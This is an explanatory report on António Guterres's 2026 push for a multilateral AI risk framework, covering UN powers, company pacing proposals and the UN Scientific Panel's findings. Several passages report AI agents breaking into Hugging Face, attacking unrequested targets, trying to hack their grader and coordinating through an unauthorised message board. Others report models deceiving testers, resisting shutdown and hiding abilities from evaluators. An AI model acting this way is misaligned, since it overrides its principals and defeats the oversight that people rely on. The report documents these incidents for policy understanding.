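# António Guterres's 2026 call for international rules on AI

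## How the UN can make rules, and what led up to the September 2026 speech

In his last address to the United Nations (UN) General Assembly, on 22 September 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for work toward a multilateral risk management framework for artificial intelligence (AI), with independent oversight, according to *Roundup* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Under such a framework, many states would agree on shared safeguards, with checks by a body that neither builds AI systems nor answers to those who do.

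Slodkowski (2026) reported for Reuters in *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* that Guterres also pressed leaders that day to end wars, act on climate change and overhaul the UN's institutions. Guterres, a former prime minister of Portugal, has led the UN since 2017. His second five-year term ends on 31 December 2026, according to *UNO* (2026) by the Austrian news agency APA, so most of the work on his call for AI rules will fall to his successor and the member states.

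### Who can bind whom

The UN has no general power to make laws. Its powers come from the UN Charter, a 1945 treaty that divides them among several organs. The Secretary-General heads the UN's staff. He can bring a threat to peace before the Security Council, appoint advisers, commission reports and speak in public, but he has no vote and cannot legally bind states, so his September 2026 call for international rules on AI is a proposal.

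Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly's resolutions are binding on internal UN matters such as the budget, but on a subject like AI they are only recommendations. A state that votes for such a resolution and later ignores it breaks a political promise but no law. The Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that member states adopted in September 2024, is also non-binding. It is the basis for the UN's two new AI bodies, an expert panel and a recurring conference. The Assembly can therefore set up forums for states to study and discuss AI without giving anyone authority over what a state or company builds.

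The UN Charter obliges every member state to carry out the decisions of the Security Council, whose fifteen members deal with threats to international peace. In 2004 the Council came close to writing general legislation with Resolution 1540, which requires all states to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. The Charter does not rule out a similar resolution on dangerous AI systems, provided the Council judged them a threat to peace. But a decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. American and Chinese companies build most frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Any binding decision would need both governments to vote for it or abstain.

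A treaty is not subject to the veto, but it binds only the states that ratify it, meaning those that formally accept it under their own constitutional procedures. In 2017, 122 states voted at a UN conference for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. It has been in force since 2021, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. A majority of countries could write an AI treaty in the same way, but it would do little about frontier AI if the countries where companies develop such systems did not join.

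All of this concerns states, but companies build most AI systems. A company's own promises are voluntary, and it can drop them without breaking a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, although a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot remove its supervisors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November.

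A national law closes that gap within one country's jurisdiction. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to label AI-generated content and requires developers of the largest systems to assess and reduce the risks of those systems. It applies to foreign developers only insofar as they serve people in South Korea.

International rules bind states, which then bind companies through national law. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, for example, governments apply common safety standards to civil aviation or notify the others where their own rules differ. Airlines mostly encounter these standards as part of their own country's law. Guterres's request has the same structure, and he did not present international rules as a replacement for national ones. At his press conference on 16 September, covered in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set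 up guardrails for AI* (2026), he called protecting citizens, including from AI, the first responsibility of any government. He said global coordination was also needed because neither AI nor its risks stop at borders.

### Guterres on AI, 2017 to 2025

Guterres had been raising the subject since his first year in office. In 2017, five years before ChatGPT, he told the General Assembly that AI had "spectacular" potential but could also disrupt jobs, global security and "the very fabric of societies", according to Johnson's timeline for UN News, *From AI to 'killer robots'*. He quoted that address in a 2026 speech published by the United Nations, repeating his description of AI as "a game changer that can boost development".

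The warning led to no institution for six years. In 2023 Guterres set up a High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of outside experts that called for global governance of the technology. The next year member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which gave the UN the mandate for its current work. A Secretary-General can do little more than gather advisers, and member states decide how much of the advice to adopt.

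In September 2025 Guterres took the matter to a Security Council debate chaired by South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung. Speakers called AI a "double-edged sword", according to the United Nations' press summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Mishra's *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council* lists the four priorities that Guterres gave governments: human control over the use of force, coherent global regulatory frameworks, the integrity of information, and a narrower gap in AI capacity between rich and poor countries. Guterres cited nuclear arms control and aviation safety as precedents, fields in which states had agreed on rules and built institutions to go with them.

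In that debate, Guterres called for a "legally binding instrument" by 2026 on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. For AI in general, Mishra reports only a call for coherent frameworks, which can consist of recommendations, treaties or both.

The dangers Guterres described in 2025 were also mostly things that people do with AI. He spoke of AI-assisted targeting in recent wars, cyberattacks on infrastructure, and faked audio and video that could derail diplomacy. Some of that emphasis reflected the debate's subject, international security. But his July 2026 speech in Geneva, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, had a similar emphasis. Johnson's report of it is largely about child safety, human rights, access for developing countries, and the electricity and water that data centres consume. It was Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist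 who co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, who told that meeting about tests in which frontier models deceived people and recognised that they were being tested.

Ten weeks later Guterres put "runaway artificial intelligence" first among three existential threats, ahead of the climate crisis and deepening inequality. He devoted nearly half of his remarks on 16 September to AI, according to *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026), a UN News report in Global Issues. He said the issue was urgent because a growing number of the people building the technology were warning about it.

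### The weeks before the speech

The alarm had begun among employees of frontier AI companies, more than 1,000 of whom signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in late July 2026. The think tank IFP later put the number of signatories at over 1,300. In the letter, as quoted in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), they asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development. They were requesting the means to slow down, which is more modest than requesting an immediate slowdown, and they looked to Washington rather than the UN to start the international effort.

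That summer, a group of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. By Amodei's account, the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task, and they tried to hack the program grading their performance. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. In August, OpenAI said it would slow work on its newest model, Astra, over cybersecurity concerns. Early in September, an Anthropic employee publicly resigned, warning of possible catastrophe, and the argument reached the general press and Congress, as Berkowitz (2026) recounted in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, published by Axios on 12 September.

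Amodei's essay prompted Berkowitz's article. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," Amodei wrote, giving two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He argued that if this went unchecked, it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He did not say how probable he thought this was.

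He uses "pacing" to mean that training and technical progress continue, but companies have time to make each model safe and outside evaluators have time to confirm it. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that even an extra year or two of such study could greatly reduce the risk.

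The plan has three steps, and they run roughly from voluntary safeguard to international agreement:

- Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators. Anthropic promised this for itself and asked governments to require it of its competitors.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects legal obstacles here and says that some forms of coordination will need government support.
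- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", and with attention to how anyone would verify compliance.

Reactions came within days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and said his company would admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right"; Berkowitz points out that Anthropic buys a good deal of data-centre capacity from Musk. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join them. According to The Indian Awaaz's *UN chief António Guterres urges global cooperation on AI safety* (2026), he held that every AI company has to ensure its own technology is safe, which would leave safeguards voluntary. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya saw the essay as a bid for market power that argued for stopping open-source AI and concentrating economic power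 in Anthropic.

Palihapitiya's suspicion is hard to test from outside, and a self-interested proposal can still be sound. A more practical problem is that a company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors. Berkowitz doubted that companies with so much money at stake would restrain themselves without assurance that their competitors were doing the same, and noted that Anthropic itself had gone back and forth on the value of slowing down unilaterally. After the essay, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, called for a national law on testing, with power to block unsafe models. In the same post, she called for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to "adversarial nations like China". That ban is in tension with the third step of Amodei's plan, which depends on an understanding with China.

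On 14 September, US President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Guterres held his press conference two days later, and the Singaporean broadcaster CNA ran the Reuters story as *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026).

Guterres was responding to the companies at least as much as to Trump. The Indian Awaaz took his remarks as a reference to Amodei's proposal, and Guterres said that the world could not ignore the concerns of those "on the frontlines" of AI development. He objected to voluntary pauses that are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied". That describes a single company's promise fairly well, but not Amodei's whole plan, which rejects a pause, puts outside evaluators first to allow verification, and ends in coordination between governments. The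 two men differ more over whom to include at the start. Amodei would begin with companies and democracies and approach authoritarian governments afterwards, while Guterres was asking rivals to work together from the outset through the UN, where they are all already members.

When Guterres addressed the General Assembly on 22 September, the Security Council had already scheduled its own meeting on AI for the following day. A UN spokesperson confirmed to ABC News that Altman would brief the Council in person and Amodei remotely (*AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday*, 2026). ABC News expected Bengio and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, to join them.

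## What Guterres asked governments to do

Guterres set out his call in four statements over ten weeks. He spoke to reporters in New York on 16 September, to the General Assembly on 22 September, to a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, and to the Security Council the next day. His requests became more detailed over time. He addressed some to the countries that lead in AI and others to every member state.

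| Request | When he made it | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|
| Share information on emerging safety risks | 22 September | Leading AI countries |
| Cooperate on testing and evaluation | 22 September | Leading AI countries; from 23 November, all member states |
| Work towards common safeguards | 22 September | Leading AI countries; from 23 November, all member states |
| Create the conditions for responsible pacing | 22 September | All member states |
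| Work towards a multilateral AI risk management framework with independent oversight | 22 September; within a year, 23 November | All member states |
| Be more open about serious incidents and near misses | 23 November | All member states |
| Help every country put the safeguards into practice | 23 November | All member states |
| Hold AI companies to account | 24 November | All member states |
| Negotiate a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons | 24 November, repeating earlier calls | All member states |

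### 16 September: the trouble with voluntary pauses

At the press conference, Guterres described the problem but made hardly any specific requests. He said that countries needed "a shared understanding" of how to develop AI responsibly and of when more powerful systems "may require stronger safeguards", Xinhua reported. Deciding when a system needs stronger safeguards means setting thresholds. For example, a model that can break into computer networks without human help might need tighter security before its developer trains it further. Several companies have such thresholds in their safety policies, but each company chooses its own and can rewrite them. Governments would have to agree on which abilities matter, how to measure them and what must happen when a model reaches a threshold.

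Guterres faulted voluntary pauses that are isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied. A pause is isolated if one developer or country stops while the rest carry on, and the remedy is for more of them to join. Global Issues, carrying a report from the UN's own news service, took "isolated" to mean limited to a few countries, though the word fits a pause by a few companies equally well. A pause is unverifiable if outsiders cannot tell whether it is real. For instance, a company could stop releasing models but keep training them in its data centres, and only inspection or some technical means of checking would reveal it. A pause is unevenly applied if one participant stops training while another merely delays a product launch, a problem that a common definition of a pause would fix.

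None of this rules out a pause that many countries join and outsiders can check, but Guterres did not call for one. If people believe that AI development should slow "when risks become too great", he said, "we need more than good intentions". He did not say whether the risks had reached that point.

Guterres called protecting citizens a government's first responsibility, and a government can meet it by passing a law without waiting for a summit. A national law also avoids one of the faults he found in voluntary pauses, because a regulator with legal powers can enter a company and check what it is doing. But one country's strict law is still isolated if a model from a country with looser rules can do harm across the border. Guterres warned of "a race to the bottom on AI safety", in which governments loosen their rules, or never write any, for fear of losing ground to a rival. He wanted international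 coordination so that countries would not undercut one another.

### 22 September: requests to the leading countries

Six days later, Guterres said in the General Assembly that the countries "leading this technological revolution" had to tell one another about new safety risks, test and evaluate models together, and move towards "common safeguards that protect us all", according to Slodkowski. The United States and China best fit his description of the leading countries.

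A government can share information about risks only if it has it, and developers are usually the first to find out that a model deceives its testers or that users can get around its safeguards. A government would therefore need a law or agreement that makes developers report such findings, an office with the expertise to understand them, and rules on what it may pass abroad. Those rules would be hard to write because a detailed account of how a model helped to design a pathogen could help someone else do the same, and would also show a rival how advanced the model is. Officials would probably describe the danger and the countermeasure but withhold the method.

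The closest existing proposal came from the United States. Two days before the address, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his government had proposed an AI safety notification mechanism to China for AI incidents with national security implications, Slodkowski reported. This would meet part of Guterres's request, but it would involve only two countries and apply mostly after something had gone wrong. Guterres wanted countries to share information on risks as they emerge.

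In the simplest form of cooperation on testing, two governments run tests on the same model and compare results, as the American and British AI safety institutes did in 2024 with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They need early access to the model and must agree on details that change the outcome, such as how many attempts the model gets at a task and which tools it may use. In a more demanding form, each country accepts the other's results, so that a developer need not repeat the same test in every market. Guterres had described the benefit in July, at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. If countries test systems and measure risk in the same way, and agree on who is responsible, "safety travels with the technology", he said, according to UNOG Newsroom's *AI Governance* (2026). He warned that the result would otherwise be a patchwork.

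Safeguards are the steps a developer takes to address the dangers found in testing its model. Typical ones are protecting the model's files against theft, making the model refuse to help with weapons, and keeping the ability to shut it down. Once countries had agreed on a list of safeguards, each government would have to write it into its own laws or licences.

### 22 September: requests to every government

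Guterres also asked all the leaders in the hall to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI" and to work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight.

Guterres uses "responsible pacing" to mean matching the speed of AI development to the ability to keep it safe. He asked for the conditions that would allow this, which is less than asking anyone to slow down. Some of those conditions can be inferred. Someone has to measure how fast AI capabilities are growing and whether safety work is keeping up. Competing companies need legal permission to coordinate, since an agreement between rivals to hold back a product can break competition law. Each participant also needs some assurance that the others will keep to the same pace. A country with no AI developers can do little except as a customer and a voter in the General Assembly,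 so in practice most of the request falls on the countries leading AI development.

To produce the framework, governments would have to send negotiators, agree on a text and change their own rules to match. Independent oversight would require more of them. An overseer would need access to unreleased models, training records and staff, and governments would have to make their companies grant it. A national institute in the United States or China might be independent of the companies there, but other countries could still doubt that it would report a serious fault in one of its own country's best models. An international overseer would reduce that doubt, but a government would have to let foreigners examine technology that it regards as a strategic asset.

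### The appeal to rivals

In the same address, Guterres urged AI rivals to come together "to manage shared existential risks", as the Cold War rivals had done after the Second World War, according to ABC News' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026). An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. While remaining adversaries, the United States and the Soviet Union opened a direct line between their capitals in 1963, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere the same year, and limited some of their missiles in 1972. Guterres's appeal therefore requires the United States and China to believe that a bad enough accident would hurt them both whoever caused it, but they need not trust each other or stop competing in AI. One weakness of the comparison is that missiles are easier to count than AI models.

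He also warned of what he calls the Great Fracture, in which the world would split into "two rival blocs", each with its own economy, technology and security arrangements, according to China Daily's *Guterres calls for unity in UNGA address* (2026). He had used the phrase in the Assembly as early as 2019, when he feared that the two largest economies would each build their own internet and AI. In 2026 he told the superpowers that their power had limits and that technological power alone could not guarantee security.

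Such a split would undermine most of what he was asking for. If each bloc had its own chips, models and tests, a fault engineers found on one side might stay unknown on the other, and neither side could easily judge how safe the other's systems were. Yet governments are deliberately causing part of this split. They restrict chip exports and guard their best models because they fear what a rival would do with them, and the same fear makes them reluctant to share safety information. On the day Guterres spoke, Trump told the Assembly that the United States totally rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

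### 23 November: a framework within a year

Two months later, at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, co-hosted by the UN and Barbados, Guterres asked member states "to develop within the next year" a "globally inclusive and principles-based" framework for managing AI risk. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) carried that wording from the news agency AFP, and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) also reported the one-year limit. In September he had asked leaders only to work towards a framework, without giving a date.

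Guterres also made a milder request. He told reporters at the close of the summit that member states should "begin discussions" on a framework, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Governments could meet both requests by starting talks soon and finishing by about November 2027. But a government could meet the milder one by attending a single meeting, so the deadline is the better measure of whether his call succeeds.

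A year is very little time. Guterres had earlier asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, and in the week before the Bridgetown summit a push by around 100 countries to negotiate one fell short, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Governments can move faster after a disaster. They adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl. But that convention covers only one narrow duty, and by then fallout had reached much of Europe. Guterres will also be out of office for most of the year he has set. He said he would advise his successor that proper control of AI was necessary for "humanity to maintain control of our world", The Express Tribune reported.

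In November, Guterres asked for a framework that is "globally inclusive" and "principles-based." "Globally inclusive" means that every member state takes part, not just the leading powers and their allies. "Principles-based" suggests general aims rather than detailed technical rules. States can agree on principles faster, and principles stay useful longer as the technology changes, but it is harder to show that anyone has broken one.

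In Bridgetown, Guterres also gave his fullest list of what the framework should contain. allAfrica lists six elements: shared safety measures, common testing methods, clear standards and safeguards, basic transparency requirements, independent checks on advanced models, and support for every country to apply them. According to The Express Tribune, he suggested that countries could start by agreeing on just the safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight.

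In September Guterres had directed the requests on testing and safeguards at the leading countries, but now they were part of a text that every member state would help to write. For a country with no frontier developers, testing mostly means checking the systems it imports. Guterres said the summit could help every country test whether AI works safely in local conditions, and he has proposed a global fund for building AI capacity. The day before the summit, the UN's Scientific Panel published a brief on the value of testing systems in local languages. Models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A government that relied on tests in English could miss these problems. Meeting the request on testing would require richer countries to provide money, training or computing power, and poorer countries to set up offices that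 could use them.

Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A government would have to define both terms, get companies to report, and share what it learned with other governments. The definitions matter because a reporting rule that covered only serious harm might have missed the summer's break-in at Hugging Face, which did little damage.

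Companies have reasons to keep quiet, since a report can bring lawsuits and bad publicity. Aviation has partly solved this problem. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which cannot punish them, and the aviation regulator waives some penalties for pilots who report. A government could offer AI companies similar protection, but it would have to decide which failures were too serious to excuse.

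Guterres was blunter about the pace of AI development than he had been in September. He said at the summit that the development of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". Taken literally, this means development would have to wait whenever safety work fell behind. He also said that the aim was not to stop innovation. Before a government could apply such a rule, it would need some way to measure how fast development and safety work were each moving.

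### 24 November: baselines and companies

The deadline does not appear in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), an account of his speech to the Security Council the next day. In that speech he again spoke of working toward a framework, but he was more specific about its content. He asked for common baselines for frontier AI systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. A baseline is a minimum that every such system would have to meet, wherever its developer was based, though any country could set stricter rules.

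Guterres asked the Council for common ways to verify risks, which means checking whether a model is as safe as its developer says. Checking whether a country is keeping its promises is a separate problem, which he had touched on in September when he objected to pauses that nobody could verify.

He also said that the companies that build AI must be accountable. "Power on this scale cannot go unaccountable," he told the Council. He argued that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because "we acted to hold their makers to account", and he wanted the same standard for AI. In most countries, a regulator must approve a new airliner or drug before it is sold, and a reactor before it starts up. The equivalent for AI would be a licence for each frontier model before its release, with inspections afterwards and a power to withdraw it. Accountability can also mean something weaker, such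 as making a company pay for damage that its system has caused. A government could do either or both, and would need a law in each case.

Governments can enforce demands on companies, but Guterres cannot. In July he had already urged major companies directly to disclose the full environmental footprint of their AI systems and to run all data centres on renewable energy by 2030, according to L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance, warns against letting technology 'vibe-code' future* (2026).

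Guterres told the Council that it had "a special duty" to keep competition over new technologies from destabilising international peace, and that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carried the greatest responsibility. Both points applied to the United States and China, which lead in AI and hold permanent seats on the Council. He also said that only humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Every nuclear-armed state would therefore have to keep AI from making that decision, even if it used AI extensively in its warning and communication systems.

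### Whether the rules would be binding

In published accounts of the four statements, Guterres uses the words "legally binding" only for a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. In Bridgetown he called the idea of a machine choosing whom to kill "absolutely unacceptable", and the next day he asked the Security Council for urgent negotiations on such a treaty. The accounts do not show him calling for a treaty on AI in general or saying that the framework should be binding under international law. The headline of Slodkowski's report mentions "AI curbs" and its first sentence says Guterres urged leaders to regulate AI, but that wording is Reuters's.

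Some of his language suggests obligation. He said that good intentions were not enough, and the list from Bridgetown includes transparency "requirements". He ended his speech to the Security Council by saying that the UN's founders understood "that power must answer to law". In July he had said that governments should adopt common approaches to testing and risk management grounded in international law, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). Existing law, such as human rights treaties, could provide that grounding without a new treaty.

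However, principles without precise duties are typical of non-binding texts such as the Global Digital Compact. The word "framework" doesn't settle whether a text is binding, because it is used for both binding and voluntary ones. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992 is a treaty. The AI Risk Management Framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023 has almost the same name as the one Guterres wants but is a voluntary guide.

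Either a treaty or a non-binding international text that each government carried out through its own binding laws would satisfy what Guterres has said, but leaving safety to the companies' promises would not. The deadline makes the non-binding text more likely, since a treaty takes effect only after enough states have ratified it, which often takes more than a year. The vagueness of his call may also help him, because a government that would refuse to discuss a treaty on AI might still join talks on a framework. He has explicitly asked for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and states have yet to start negotiating one.

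### Thresholds, overseer and penalties

Guterres spoke of frontier systems and advanced models but gave no threshold for either, so a government that wanted to do everything he asked would not know which AI systems he meant. Regulators could set a threshold by the computing power used in training, as EU law does when it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Computing power is fairly easy to measure, but such a threshold misses smaller models that better training methods have made just as capable. A threshold based on what a model can do would match the danger more closely, but it depends on tests that countries have yet to agree on. Guterres also did not say how to recognise the point at which risks become too great and development should slow.

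Guterres also left the overseer undefined. He wants it to be independent and credible, and he wants advanced models to be independently evaluated. A new international agency, a network of national institutes, or officially accredited private auditors could do that work. Governments would have to decide who appoints and pays the evaluators, and whether the evaluators can demand access to a model or only request it. In Bridgetown he insisted that the UN had the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body in which the whole world has a seat. Yet he also said that the institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, were "today not adequately equipped" for the shift of power from states to a few companies and individuals, allAfrica reported. By his own account, the UN needs deep reform, which usually takes far longer than the year he allowed for the framework.

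Guterres proposed no penalty for a company or country that ignored the framework. French President Emmanuel Macron went further in a video message to the Bridgetown summit, arguing that market access should depend on agreement to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. Governments could apply that penalty without creating a new body, and it would have the most effect if the governments of several large markets applied it together. It would have much less effect on companies in the United States or China, which have large markets at home.

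Guterres told the Security Council that countries should use the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel "to build effective cooperation". Neither can inspect a model, write a binding rule or impose a penalty.

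## The UN bodies and talks on AI that the call builds on

The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue were still new when Guterres recommended them to the Security Council in November 2026. Between them they had produced a preliminary report and some shorter briefs, and held one two-day conference. Guterres had also proposed a fund to help poorer countries build AI skills and computing power. The talks on autonomous weapons are much older and follow different rules.

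### The Global Digital Compact and resolution 79/325

Most of these plans go back to Guterres's High-Level Advisory Body on AI. Its final report recommended a scientific panel, a global dialogue, a global fund and a network for building AI skills, according to remarks by Guterres that the United Nations published. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, member states decided to create the panel and start the dialogue. For the fund, they only asked the Secretary-General, in paragraph 63, to report on voluntary ways to pay for AI capacity, according to the policy observatory Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*.

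The Compact left open who would sit on the panel and what the dialogue would do. States negotiated those details for months and adopted them on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325, with no state asking for a vote. *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* (Mishra and Manger, 2025) called the resolution a "timely and substantive step" at a time when consensus was hard to come by.

The UN General Assembly's four-page resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), restricts both bodies to civilian AI. It gives them no budget, so Guterres had to find staff within existing resources. It invites governments, companies and foundations to contribute money, as long as they do so publicly. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the two bodies when it reviews the Compact in the session that opens in September 2027.

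### The Scientific Panel and its members

The Panel summarises existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It must give the UN one report a year and can add thematic briefs when it sees a need. States asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can tell governments how reliable current safety tests are but not which law to pass. The resolution gives the Panel no right to demand data from companies or governments.

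Guterres picked the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates through an open call, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer. The United States and China each have two members and Russia has one. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and the co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and the journalist Maria Ressa of the Philippines.

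Panel members serve in a personal capacity for three years and must disclose conflicts of interest. The resolution bars UN employees from the Panel but not employees of AI companies. States probably accepted this because so much of the expertise is in those companies, but it means the Panel's independence depends heavily on disclosure.

The General Assembly appointed the scientific panel's 40 members as a single list in February 2026. Such appointments often pass without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded one. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

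The United Nations' meeting record, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, gives reasons for the American and Ukrainian positions but not for those of Paraguay or Tunisia. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank.

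Some supporters had conditions too. The British delegate urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. China's delegate wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue.

### What the Panel reported in July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after its members took office. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

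Its central finding is that AI is improving faster than anyone can measure or govern it. The Panel cites research in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become three to eight times longer between annual reports. Tests are also becoming less useful, because models score almost perfectly on a growing number of them and some models may have memorised the answers during training.

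Of the Panel's findings, its criticism of safety testing bears most directly on Guterres's request for independent oversight. The companies that build frontier models also design most of the safety tests for them, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The Panel concluded that without independent assessment like that of medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety depends largely on the developers' goodwill.

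The Panel also doubts that people can reliably keep control of AI agents. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, and could then hide dangerous abilities from their evaluators. The Panel found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and it found growing evidence that they sometimes don't. It added that putting a human reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome. It wanted human oversight to be measurable, with clear expectations about when people can intervene and what they can reverse.

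Much of the report is about who has power over AI. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China has 15 percent. Private companies built 91 percent of the notable models of 2025. Most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. Such a government could sign an agreement on common safeguards but would have to rely on others to judge whether a model met them.

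Other findings concern harm AI is already doing. Chatbots that flatter users and confirm their beliefs have been linked to severe mental health crises and deaths. Image generators have made sexual images of children easier to produce. AI also handles some languages poorly. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

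The Panel was less sure about jobs and biological weapons. One American study found a relative fall of about 15 percent in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect. AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological agents, but the Panel could not say how far this raises the risk of a deliberate pandemic. It also found little evidence on whether existing AI rules work. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, and found that few measure their real-world effects.

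This leaves governments with what the Panel calls an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence before they make big decisions, but if they wait for it, they may act too late.

The report represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. The Panel cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose lead author is Bengio, for its statements about developers' goodwill and the evidence dilemma. The same conclusion in both reports therefore does not count as two independent findings.

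The Panel can publish thematic briefs much faster than its annual report. As the General Assembly opened in September, it published one on AI agents that covered the break-in at Hugging Face two months earlier. The agents had escaped their test environments and coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Panel can explain such an incident to every government once enough information is available, but it has no right to investigate one that a company keeps secret.

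### The Global Dialogue in Geneva and New York

The Global Dialogue is a yearly conference of up to two days where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss cooperation and share experience. It makes no binding decisions. Two co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres had described the meeting as the first at which every country had a seat at the table, though about 30 member states did not send a delegation.

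The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions in the consultations beforehand. Governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reported in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Governments would have to negotiate Guterres's framework, and many would probably want money, training or computing power in return for agreeing to safety rules.

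Participants at the first Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence discussed AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who emphasised adoption and economic growth. The European Union's representative asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Guterres used the opening to propose a child safety pledge. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he asked companies not to offer children any AI system without child-specific testing and independent oversight. In that speech he asked for independent oversight only of systems that children can reach.

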